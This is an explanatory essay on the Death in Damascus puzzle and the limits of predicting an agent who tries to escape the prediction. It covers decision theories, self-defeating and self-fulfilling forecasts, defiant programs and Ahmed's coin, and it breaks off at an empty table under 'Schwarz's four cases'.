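# Can an agent escape a predictor that anticipates its escape plan?

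## The problem of a predictor that allows for the escape attempt

Death in Damascus is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A man learns that Death plans to take him the next day, flees to another city and meets Death there, because Death had expected him to flee. Philosophers use the puzzle to compare rules of rational choice, but anyone trying to avoid a predictor faces the same difficulty. A predictor here is anyone or anything that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, such as a goalkeeper who dives before the kicker strikes the ball or a predator that heads for the point its prey is about to reach. If the forecast already accounts for the escape attempt, even an ingenious route may work no better than standing still, and the agent has to work out what, if anything, the predictor has failed to foresee.

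### The appointment in Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave the story the form that philosophers now use. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death finds him hiding there. The man says he expected Death to look for him in Damascus. Death replies that seeing him in Damascus was a surprise, because their appointment was always for Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper cite a version from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* (1934) that John O'Hara printed at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934), and they have no doubt that the story is much older.

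They added that Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and a place, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city where he is at that time. The entries are made weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. Death tells the man that he has an appointment tomorrow but doesn't name the city. If Death had named it, the man could have escaped by going to the other one. A prediction that the agent does not learn before acting is a sealed prediction.

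Death's surprise matters more than it seems to, because the meeting Death had not expected sends the man to Aleppo, where the book had already placed him. The forecast had therefore accounted for the meeting, the warning and the panic that followed, weeks before any of it happened.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put prices on the story. The man values his life at $1,000. Staying in Damascus costs him nothing and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. Death chose his city yesterday by a forecast and must stick to it. He is a perfect predictor, and the man knows all of this. On paper there are four outcomes:

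| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays in Damascus | $0 (dies) | $1,000 (lives) |
| The man flees to Aleppo | $999 (lives, pays for the journey) | −$1 (dies, pays for the journey) |

Suppose first that the man treats Death's location as settled and compares his two options in each case. If Death is in Damascus, fleeing is better by $999. If Death is in Aleppo, staying is better by $1,001. Neither act is better in both cases, so he needs some idea of where Death is, and his best clue is his own intention. Once he leans towards Aleppo, he has grounds to think that Death is there, which is a reason to stay. Leaning towards staying likewise gives him a reason to flee. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, quote Gibbard and Harper's summary of the problem: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Khan (2023),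 in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, calls this decision instability and finds it again when survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1, so it does not depend on the penalty for fleeing being tiny compared with the value of survival.

Now suppose he accepts that Death predicts perfectly. Only two of the four outcomes in the table can then occur, because the two in which he lives require Death to have predicted wrongly. If he stays, Death predicted Damascus, and he dies with his dollar. If he flees, Death predicted Aleppo, and he dies a dollar poorer. Decision theories disagree about which way of reading the table should guide his choice, but he dies in whichever city he settles on.

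Death doesn't have to be perfect for this. Say that Death is right 99 times in 100, whichever city the man picks. Over many such encounters, people who stay and people who flee both survive 1% of the time, but those who stay average $10 and those who flee average $9. Fleeing does better on average only when Death predicts flights less accurately than stays, and at these prices a gap of just over a tenth of a percentage point is enough. A predictor that assumed everyone would be at home tomorrow would have such a gap, because it would foresee every stay and no flights.

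### What the predictor has to foresee

The man's act is what he ends up doing, here either staying or fleeing. His plan is the rule that determines which he does. The plan may be simply "flee", or it may include conditions, changes of mind or a coin toss.

The weakest predictor foresees only the agent's first inclination, which is what he would do if nothing disturbed him. Suppose the keeper of the appointment book knows only that the man lives in Damascus and has no business in Aleppo. The keeper will write "Damascus", and if the man takes fright, buys a camel for a dollar and rides to Aleppo, he will survive.

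Death in the story does better than this, because his foresight takes into account any reactions to his own activities, as Shulman (2012) writes in *Future Filter Fatalism*, a short commentary on the case. That is enough to catch a frightened man. A calmer man might reason that Death expects him to run, and so stay where he is and keep both his life and his dollar. To catch him, the predictor has to anticipate that reasoning too, but a man who expects this will flee after all. At each stage, a man can escape a predictor that stops one reversal short of his own reasoning.

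If the man's plan has no element of chance, he cannot escape a predictor that knows both the whole plan and the circumstances in which he will carry it out. Such a plan leads to only one act in any given circumstances, however many times he doubles back first. Knowing the plan alone may not be enough. Suppose he plans to leave if it rains at dawn. Death could know this plan completely and still not know where to wait, unless Death can also forecast the weather.

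The man can deliberately create that kind of unknown with a random device. He fixes the probability of each act and lets a draw, such as a coin flip, choose between them. Knowing the probabilities still helps Death. If the man will flee with a probability of 30%, Death waits in Damascus, and the man survives 30% of the time. With two cities, the man's best option is to make the probabilities equal, so that knowing them gives Death no advantage and the man has an even chance of surviving. Death would have to foresee the result of the draw to reduce that chance to zero.

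Writers on the puzzle have mostly stipulated whether the man can escape Death by randomizing, and their stipulations differ. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, quotes Harper, one of the story's two original authors, as assuming in 1986 that Death can predict which random plan a person adopts but not how the chance device comes out. Levinstein and Soares assume the opposite. Their man can flip a mental coin whose results show no pattern he can detect, but the coin is only pseudo-random and Death foresees every toss. The man therefore dies each time, and when the coin sends him to Aleppo he also pays for the journey. They then consider a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which the journey is free and a stranger offers the man, for $1, a truly indeterministic coin that Death can predict no better than chance. Without the coin he is certain to die. With it he has a 50% chance of living, worth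 $499 on average after paying for the coin.

The two coins could feel exactly alike to the man. He doesn't know where he will end up in either case, and he can't infer from his own ignorance whether Death knows. It is easy to slip from one coin to the other, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They set their version of the story in a deterministic world, where Death predicts people perfectly from a detailed observation of the past. Later they offer the man a truly random coin, which could not exist in such a world, so the offer changes the problem. We can't say whether a random plan can help until we specify which kind of coin the man has.

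Lu considers two ways Death could have this much foresight. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour. These could capture his habits, but not how he responds to the warning, because he has never met Death before. Alternatively, Death might have access to the man's beliefs and desires and simulate his reasoning, including his response to the warning and every reversal of his plan. But Lu argues that if the man's deliberation leaves him evenly balanced between the cities, his reasons don't determine which one he chooses, so even a perfect simulation of his reasoning would not reveal his choice.

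Lu takes this as strong grounds for suspecting that the version with the coin is not a genuine decision problem. That seems too quick, because a copy of the man's brain could capture whatever breaks the tie even though a copy of his reasons would miss it, provided that the tie-breaker is a physical process that follows from the brain's prior state. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that foresight is a single ability that predictors have to different degrees. Past records are good for predicting habits but poor for predicting reactions to something new. Simulated reasoning can predict reactions and whole plans, but may still fail to predict the draw.

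Timing also affects how much a predictor needs to foresee. Lu gives the example of a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's face and small muscle movements. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of his shot, and Lu advises him to press the button at the precise moment of the kick. If he pressed it earlier, the gadget might leave traces in his body that the goalkeeper could read. A predictor that keeps watching doesn't need to foresee the random result if it can see it in time to react. Death chose his city yesterday and cannot change it, so if he could not foresee the coin toss then, the man loses nothing by tossing the coin in front of him today.

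### What counts as an escape

So far "escape" has had three meanings. It can mean certain survival, which flight achieves against a predictor that knows only the man's habits. It can mean likely survival. The man would live nine times out of ten if he chose among ten cities by an equal-odds draw that Death could not foresee. Or it can mean a better chance of survival than the alternatives offer. The indeterministic coin allows escape only in this third sense, because it gives him a 50% chance where any choice of his own gave him none.

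People can agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about whether escape is possible, because they mean different things by "escape". One person may say that the coin cannot save the man from Death, meaning that it doesn't guarantee survival, while another says that he would be mad not to buy it, because it improves his chances. Both are right. A better chance of survival is the easiest kind of escape to achieve, but also the easiest to oversell. A plan that raises the odds of survival from one in a million to two in a million is better than the alternatives, even though almost everyone who adopts it dies.

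A choice can also leave the agent better off without being an escape in any sense. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the man's life is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000. They regard the $1,000,000 as lost and advise him to stay at home in Damascus. He still dies there, but he saves the $1,000.

The difference between a better chance and a likely success also matters a great deal in a second case, one without Death. As far as anyone can tell, no civilization has spread visibly through space, although one might have arisen on any of a vast number of planets. The Great Filter is whatever stops almost all lifeless planets from producing such a civilization. It may lie behind us, for instance in the origin of life. A late filter is one whose main obstacle lies ahead of civilizations at our stage. If the filter is late, almost every civilization that got as far as ours went on to fail,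 including any that saw the danger and planned against it. If we also assume typicality, meaning that we resemble those civilizations in the respects that matter, their failure becomes a forecast of ours that already accounts for our precautions. Typicality then plays the same role as Death's foresight in the story. Shulman drew this parallel, and he allowed that a strategy might improve our chances even while we remained almost certain to fail.

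Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and none can replace the others. A proof can establish that some forecast or some escape is impossible under stated assumptions, and a thought experiment can test a rule of choice against a predictor whose powers the author stipulates, but neither can show whether such a predictor exists. Laboratory studies can measure how well people and animals prevent a real predictor from anticipating their next act. Field records can show whether they succeed when a goal, a meal or money depends on it, though what the predictor knew is usually much less certain.

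## Logical limits on foreseeing and announcing a choice

A revealed prediction is a forecast that the agent learns in time to react to it. An agent who has resolved to do the opposite of whatever he is told will falsify every revealed prediction about which of two things he will do. Death never tells the man in Damascus which city is in the appointment book, but suppose he had to, and suppose the man has made this resolution. If Death says "You will be in Damascus tomorrow", the man rides to Aleppo. If Death says "You will be in Aleppo", the man stays in Damascus. Death can make only these two announcements, and either would turn out false, however much he knows about the man.

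Anyone who knows that the man has resolved to do the opposite of what Death tells him, and who hears what Death says, can still predict where he will go. The man is therefore as easy to steer as one who always obeys. Death could write "Aleppo" in the book, say "Damascus" aloud and wait in Aleppo. The entry in the book is a sealed prediction, and it is right because it allows for the effect of the false announcement. Death could also say nothing and forecast what the man will do when he has heard nothing.

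The defiance argument assumes an agent who can still do either act when he hears the forecast, and who cares more about defeating it than about which act he does. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls such an agent contrapredictive. Scriven requires that the value of doing something unpredicted exceed the largest difference in value between the acts when they are predicted. The man in Damascus easily meets this condition, since he values his life far more than the dollar the journey costs.

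Scriven argues that the man could defy the forecast even if the predictor knew everything about him. In his experiment, someone guesses aloud whether the man will turn his head left or right, and the man turns it the other way. Scriven reckons that each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten defied guesses, the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand. The arithmetic is hardly necessary, as Scriven more or less admits, because people can easily train themselves to turn right when they hear "left", and a machine with two wires crossed can do the same.

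### Predictions that the agent works out for himself

Scriven wanted to show that an agent can be unpredictable even to someone who doesn't announce the prediction. Agents can often infer a prediction without being told. When an insurer refuses a driver collision coverage because of his record, the driver can infer that the insurer expects another crash, and he may drive carefully enough to prove the insurer wrong. Even without such a hint, he could reconstruct the prediction if he knew what information the predictor had and could reason from it equally well.

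Scriven turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the agent will flee, and he does flee. The agent knows this information and has time to work out what it implies, so he learns before acting that the predictor expects him to flee. Being contrapredictive, he stays, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore either contain a mistake or imply nothing about which act he will choose. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Staying silent doesn't help the predictor, because there is no correct forecast to withhold.

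This protection would be remarkable, since the man in Damascus could get it without a coin, just by knowing whatever Death knows about him. Even on Scriven's account, it has a limit. The number of predictors an agent can falsify is at most one less than the number of acts open to him. If he can go only to Damascus or Aleppo, and one predictor forecasts Damascus while another forecasts Aleppo, one of them will be right.

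In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson explained that the predictor can't succeed by working out a forecast and then reversing it, because the agent reproduces whatever the predictor finally concludes, after any number of reversals, and defies that. Their own objection to Scriven's proof concerns the amount of calculation. To finish, the predictor must work out what the agent will do, which includes much of the agent's own calculation. The agent must in turn reproduce the predictor's calculation, including the part about the agent. Scriven's proof assumes that both can finish when pitted against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this unstated assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

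It can fail, for example, when each side can foresee the other only by going through every step of the other's reasoning and then taking one more to draw the conclusion. If the agent takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001 to foresee him, but then the agent needs 1,002 to foresee the predictor. No pair of numbers satisfies both requirements. If the predictor can take more steps, the agent has to act before he has worked out the forecast, and the forecast is right. If the agent can take more, the predictor has no forecast by the deadline and can only guess.

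So for any agent there could be a predictor able to foresee his choice, and for any predictor there could be an agent able to escape it. Scriven needed the stronger claim that a single agent could escape every possible predictor. Giving the agent unlimited time to think doesn't establish this, because a predictor could have unlimited time too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both would then calculate forever and the agent would never act.

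The objection defeats Scriven's general claim, but his argument still applies to many real predictors, whose methods are public and take little calculation. If a psychologist forecasts a man's choice from a standard questionnaire and a published theory, the man can apply the theory to his own answers and do something else. Lewis and Richardson would say, correctly, that the psychologist hasn't done enough calculation to predict this man, but he still escapes the prediction.

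### Announcements that come true

A public forecast can sometimes be correct when it is a number rather than a choice between two acts. Suppose that when a crowd is told a share *x* of its members will flee, a share 0.9 − 0.8*x* does. Then 90% flee if the crowd is told that nobody will, and 10% flee if it is told that everybody will. The forecast matches the outcome when *x* = 0.9 − 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5, so if the forecaster announces that half will flee, half do. A forecast that remains correct after people react to it is called a fixed point.

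The correct prediction to announce may differ from the correct one to keep secret. If 70% of the crowd would flee without hearing a forecast, then 70% is the correct secret prediction, but announcing it would reduce the share who flee to 34%.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 study of election polls, showed that under quite general conditions some public forecast will be correct even after people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out what the two proofs share. Let *P* be the public forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome after people have reacted to it. If the outcome stays within fixed bounds and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then *R*(*P*) equals *P* for some *P*.

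Both proofs rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from topology, but the reason is easy to see for a single share between 0 and 1. The gap *R*(*P*) − *P* can't be negative when *P* is 0, because no share is below 0, and it can't be positive when *P* is 1, because no share is above 1. The gap changes without jumping as *P* rises from 0 to 1, so it must be zero for some value of *P*, and announcing that value is correct.

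Suppose the forecaster faces one man instead of a crowd, and the man flees exactly when the announced probability that he will flee is below 50%. He is certain to flee if told 30%, and certain to stay if told 50% or 80%. The true probability is therefore always 0% or 100%, but he flees if told 0% and stays if told 100%, so no forecast can be correct. The true probability jumps from 100% to 0% when the announcement reaches 50%, whereas a continuous curve would have equalled the announcement at some point. Even the best announcement, 50%, is wrong by 50 percentage points.

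The crowd could consist entirely of people as abrupt as this man. Suppose 10% flee and 10% stay whatever they hear. Each of the remaining 80% flees when the announced share is below a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the announced share is *x*, the share who flee is then exactly 0.9 − 0.8*x*. Each person switches abruptly, but at a different point, so the total changes smoothly. (In a finite crowd it changes in steps of one person, and the best announcement may miss by up to half a person.) A pursuer also learns very little about any one person from a correct announcement about the crowd, because it doesn't identify which half will flee.

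To defeat every statistical forecast, an agent therefore has to react abruptly. Scriven suggests that a man who learns he is predicted to pick from a certain half of his options *r*% of the time can instead do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. This defeats the forecast unless *r* is 50, when the two percentages are the same and the forecast is right.

Scriven's argument was stronger for elections, where he thought a jump at 50% was quite plausible because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 5% of all voters would desert her if a poll showed her winning. She would lose with 47% if the pollster announced a win and win with 52% if the pollster announced a defeat, so either forecast would be wrong. If only 1% of voters would desert her, the pollster could correctly announce 51%. Whether a public forecast can be right thus depends on how many people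 react at the same point and how close the contest is.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions of social events have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had found that for markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

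A correct announcement can also exist even if no one is able to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that the forecaster has to know the whole function *R*, including how far people believe the forecast. If half the crowd ignores the announcement and flees at the old rate of 70%, the total share that flees becomes 0.8 − 0.4*x*, and the fixed point moves from 50% to about 57%. A forecaster who doesn't know about the sceptics and announces 50% will see 60% flee.

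In Palacio-Vera's own model, the outcome depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it tend to settle at a stable level of traffic. A forecaster can correctly announce that level if it can be predicted privately. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. If they fully believe a public forecast, they can make it true even when nobody could have made a correct private one.

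### The Unexpected Clanging

Every forecast can fail even if the agent isn't defiant and takes no action. In *The Unexpected Clanging*, a puzzle posted online as a variation on Death in Damascus, an observer faces two boxes, one of which holds a toy monkey that will clang its cymbal in an hour. Three seconds before the clang, she settles on a final estimate, *p*, of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. An AI called Omega, which can simulate her deliberation perfectly, predicted *p* before she entered the room. It placed the monkey in the first box with probability *p*/2, or with certainty if *p* is 0 or she forms no estimate. She knows this rule.

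If *p* is greater than 0, her estimate is right only if *p* = *p*/2, which is true only when *p* = 0 and so contradicts the assumption. If *p* is 0, the true probability is 1. Refusing to estimate doesn't help either, because the monkey is then certain to be in the first box. Once she concludes this, she has an estimate of 1, and the true probability is one half. As soon as her last estimate is fixed, she knows that it is wrong. Halving it in time wouldn't have helped, because Omega would have foreseen the smaller number and halved that.

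The table compares the puzzle with the cases of the crowd and the lone man. A forecast in the top row is correct if the same number appears below it.

| Forecast or estimate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the crowd that flees | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the lone man flees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that the monkey is in the first box | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

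The puzzle has no correct estimate only because of the exception at 0, without which an estimate of 0 would be correct. Even with the exception, the observer can make her error as small as she likes. An estimate of 0.01 is wrong by only 0.005, and a commenter on the puzzle pointed out that under any ordinary reward for accuracy she could get arbitrarily near the maximum. Forecasters do much worse with the lone man, always missing by at least one half. No estimate is correct in either case, so the absence of a fixed point doesn't tell us how accurate an estimate can be.

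The puzzle was meant to show that the world can depend on what people expect even when they don't act on those expectations. It also puts the observer in a different position from everyone else in the room. If her final estimate is 0.4, a bystander who knows this can correctly put the probability at exactly 0.2, provided that she doesn't adopt the bystander's figure. Other commenters proposed letting a quantum device pick the estimate, but that changes the problem, as the truly random coin did for the man in Damascus.

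### Programs that defy their predictor

A computer program can do what the defiant man does, and this limits what can be predicted by calculation. *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) uses a version of the standard proof. Suppose that a program A could take any program and any input, and always work out in finite time whether the output would be 0 or 1. A programmer could then write a second program, R, which takes a program's code as input, uses A to find out what that program would output on its own code, and outputs the opposite. When R is run on its own code, A has to predict the output of that same run. R then outputs the opposite of whatever A predicts, so A is wrong, and no program like A can exist.

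The proof doesn't support Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth's further claims that free will must be uncomputable and lie outside physics, and that machines which run on ordinary logic can't simulate it. R, an ordinary program a few lines longer than A, defies its predictor as well as any person could.

Something other than A can also predict R easily. Suppose that A always finishes within a million steps. R needs slightly more, because it has to run A and then reverse the answer. Another program with two million steps can run R to the end and report what it does. Under the time hierarchy theorem in computer science, programs can, roughly, solve more problems when they have more running time, but this doesn't mean that predicting an agent takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Aaronson (2013) explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a program that takes about *n* to the power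 2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n* squared steps, so Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him.

Bob has no such margin over himself. If he tries to foresee his decision by simulating all of his deliberation, the simulation has to include his attempt to simulate it, and he can't finish before he has decided. He can still use shortcuts to predict some of his choices. Most people can correctly predict that they will eat breakfast tomorrow, because they don't have to simulate every thought that leads to it and don't want to prove themselves wrong.

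A program can handle questions about itself better by answering with probabilities. A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps revising them so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount. It can be given a new sentence each day that is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below one half on that day. Whichever way the inductor leans, the sentence turns out the other way. Its probabilities for these sentences nevertheless approach one half. If they stayed clearly lower, the sentences would keep coming true and a gambler could profit by betting on them. Betting against them would be profitable if the probabilities stayed clearly higher. Close to one half, bets that vary smoothly with the inductor's probability can't exploit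 the remaining difference. The inductor ends up treating the sentences like tosses of a fair coin, although its own probabilities determine whether each one is true.

A commenter on *The Unexpected Clanging* wondered how a logical inductor would handle Omega, and noted that a computable rule applied to exact real numbers must be continuous, so it always has a fixed point. No program could apply Omega's rule to an estimate received only as an endless string of decimals, because after any number of zeros it still couldn't tell whether the estimate was exactly 0. But an observer with limited time gives a short answer such as 0 or 0.4, and a program can easily apply the rule to that.

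Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, turn program R into a design for a laboratory experiment. A single photon enters an interferometer, which splits its path in two and recombines the paths, and then one of two detectors clicks. A controller runs a predictor on a complete description of the experiment, including the controller itself, to forecast which detector will click. The controller then adjusts one of the paths so that the photon reaches the other detector. The layout has to delay the photon until the adjustment is complete. Giving the predictor a source of randomness doesn't help it, because the controller reacts to whatever forecast it produces.

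None of this adds a new limit on prediction. Wani and colleagues state that the obstruction is computational and unrelated to quantum indeterminacy, that David Wolpert had already proved the general result, and that conventional reversible computing would suffice in principle. They also state that this is a worst case, so a predictor that fails on this one contrived experiment may do well on nearly all others. Their contribution is to engineering. They calculate that the extra time and hardware grow only moderately with the size of the predictor, and they give a design rule for machines that analyse themselves. Under this rule, a forecast about the current run may go into a log or change later runs, but it must not reach any control that affects the result it forecasts. In the terms used here, the prediction stays sealed until the run is over.

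### A predictor that keeps silent

People can follow the same rule. Aaronson imagines that Alice seals her prediction of Bob's choice in an envelope, which he opens only after choosing. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent. In a common version, she joins a long random string to her prediction, scrambles the two with a function that nobody can practically reverse, and gives Bob the result. After he chooses, she reveals the prediction and the string, and he repeats the scrambling to check that she hasn't changed her answer. Without the random string, he could scramble "stay" and "flee" himself and see which matched. Either method lets Alice prove that she predicted his choice without giving him anything to defy. Aaronson thinks that if she could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the predictions beforehand.

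The envelope doesn't protect Alice from the agent in Scriven's proof, because if Bob has all her information and can finish her calculation, he can work out what is inside without opening it. She therefore needs an advantage as well as silence, either more computing power than Bob or a fact about him that he doesn't know she has. Scriven accepts that the second advantage can work when the agent wrongly believes that he knows everything the predictor knows about him, draws a definite forecast from that, and defies it. A predictor who knows of the mistake can foresee the defiance. Scriven advises anyone with such secret information to save it for an occasion when a great deal is at stake, because acting on it may reveal that it exists.

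Aaronson considers it an open question in physics whether anyone could gather enough information about a human brain to predict its choices. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, and nobody yet knows whether the details that can't be copied affect what people decide. The paradoxes of prediction won't protect Bob from being predicted, but these details may if they affect his decisions.

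In the original story, Death keeps the forecast secret and has the advantage because the man cannot reconstruct it, so the man gains nothing by resolving to do the opposite of what Death predicts.

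## What decision theories tell the agent to do

The man in Damascus still has to decide where to spend tomorrow, and he cannot learn or work out where Death will be. Philosophers have three main rules for making such a choice. Each rule multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, but the probabilities differ from rule to rule.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the results, so he considers how probable each outcome is given that he does the act. His life is worth $1,000 and the journey costs $1. Because Death predicts perfectly, either act is conclusive evidence that he will die, but fleeing would also cost him $1, so he stays.

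A functional decision theorist also stays. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output that would be best if its decision procedure produced it everywhere anyone runs or models that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. Death's model would likewise have produced the same output as the man's own procedure, so he would die whether he fled or stayed, and fleeing would cost him a dollar.

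Evidential and functional decision theory disagree when an act is good news but changes nothing that matters. In an example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains that he sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that she has no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites.

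Functional decision theory also makes the man's choice depend on how Death predicts. Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who goes only by eye colour, and say that this prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. If Death waited in Aleppo for every blue-eyed man because most blue-eyed men flee, a blue-eyed functional decision theorist who knew this would treat Death's location as fixed and stay in Damascus, this time to save his life.

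Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a fixed calculation had a different result. Levinstein and Soares, who defend the theory, acknowledge that it is unfinished, because nobody has a full theory of such suppositions or of how closely a predictor's model must resemble the agent's procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong.

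### A choice that undermines itself

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act expected to cause the best results. Death picked his city yesterday, so nothing the man does now can change that choice. If *p* is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 1000*p* and fleeing is worth 1000(1 − *p*) − 1.

Suppose the man is 90% sure he will stay. He then puts *p* at 0.1, which makes staying worth $100 and fleeing worth $899, so he decides to flee. But once he is sure he will flee, he is also sure Death is in Aleppo, so staying looks better by $1,001. If he applies the rule in this simple way, he reverses his decision whenever he becomes confident of it.

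Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed versions of the theory in which deliberation takes time. The man leans gradually towards whichever act looks better and revises his estimate of Death's location as he does so. Joyce's reason for making him wait is that his own calculations are evidence. If fleeing looks attractive, he is more likely to flee, so Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and he shouldn't act until he has taken this into account. He stops when the two acts look equally good:

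1000*p* = 1000(1 − *p*) − 1

2000*p* = 999

*p* = 0.4995

Because Death predicts perfectly, *p* is also the man's probability that he will flee. He ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and 49.95% confident that he will flee. The two would be equal if the journey were free, and a $100 journey would lower *p* to 0.45.

Theorists disagree about what he should do next. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits either act, while Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what the man should believe. If he can toss a mental coin, he will want one whose odds match the beliefs that make staying and fleeing look equally good. If the coin kept him in Damascus 60% of the time, he would think there was a 60% chance that Death was there, and fleeing would look better by $199.

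At the balance point, both acts look worth $499.50 to the man. A post called *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* (CDT is causal decision theory and FDT is functional decision theory) compares this figure with what he actually gets. If Death foresees how he will break the tie, he dies every time and pays for the journey 49.95% of the time, so he loses just under 50 cents on average. His estimate is wrong because it treats his location and Death's as independent draws with the same odds, when they always match.

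In the post's next version, a random device breaks the tie instead of the man's own mind. He chooses a probability of fleeing, *x*, and the device sends him to Aleppo with that probability. Death foresees both *x* and the draw. If the man considers each value of *x* and allows for Death's foresight, he finds that he will always die and will pay *x* dollars on average. He therefore sets *x* to 0 and stays at home, as a functional decision theorist would. The device changes what he ought to do without affecting his chances of survival, which is an odd result for a theory in which only effects are supposed to matter.

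His original estimate would have been about right against a weaker opponent. The post describes an "Average Death" who knows the man's probabilities but not the result of his draw, and picks a city by a separate draw with the same odds. The man's best probability of fleeing is then 0.49975, and he survives about half the time. Balanced deliberation leads him to nearly the same probability of fleeing against either opponent, although the stronger one always kills him.

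### Ahmed's coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) uses this weakness to attack causal decision theory. The example of the coin toss that Death can't predict comes from this paper. The man can travel from Damascus to Aleppo for free. For a small fee, a merchant will toss the coin for him, and he then goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death is very good at predicting whether he will pay for the toss, and where he will go if he doesn't.

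Lu reproduces Ahmed's payoffs, in which survival is worth 10 and Δ stands for the fee:

| | The man rides | The man stays | The man buys the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death waits in Aleppo, coin lands heads | 0 | 10 | −Δ |
| Death waits in Aleppo, coin lands tails | 0 | 10 | 10 − Δ |
| Death waits in Damascus, coin lands heads | 10 | 0 | 10 − Δ |
| Death waits in Damascus, coin lands tails | 10 | 0 | −Δ |

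The coin comes up heads half the time wherever Death is, so buying it is worth 5 − Δ. If *p* is again the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10*p* and riding is worth 10(1 − *p*). Those two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Whatever the man believes about Death's location, at least one city therefore looks better than the coin to a causal decision theorist, even if the fee is a cent. Yet the coin would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to a half. Evidential decision theorists buy it, because buying it would be much better news than choosing either city.

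Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, critics have similarly asked causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In the problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Evidential and functional decision theorists take only the opaque box and usually leave with $1,000,000. Causal decision theorists take both, because the contents are already settled and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, and they usually leave with $1,000.

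According to Lu, Joyce answers that the comparison is unfair because people who take one box usually have a million dollars in front of them, while those who take both usually have an empty box and could not have become rich whatever they did. This answer doesn't carry over to Ahmed's case, where everyone faces one safe city and one deadly one, whether or not they buy the coin. Those who refuse the coin have the same opportunities as those who buy it but nearly always end up in the deadly city, which makes this case harder for causal decision theory than Newcomb's boxes.

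Lu suggests that causal decision theorists may have to accept the unwelcome verdict and refuse the coin. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that risk aversion can explain away some of the theory's other troubles with unstable choices, but concedes that Ahmed's example shows it isn't a complete answer. Solomon regards the right causal response to pure instability as an open problem.

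### Schwarz's four cases

Schwarz answered Ahmed in a post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He points out that a causal decision theorist can't settle on either city, since settling on one makes the other look better. She ends up exactly undecided, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. The result will look random to her. Schwarz quotes William Harper's description of such an agent, who "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

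She therefore has a free coin in her head, and Ahmed's example works only if Death can foresee that coin but not the merchant's. Schwarz scores both theories under every combination:

| What Death can foresee | Average payoff, causal theory | Average payoff, evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
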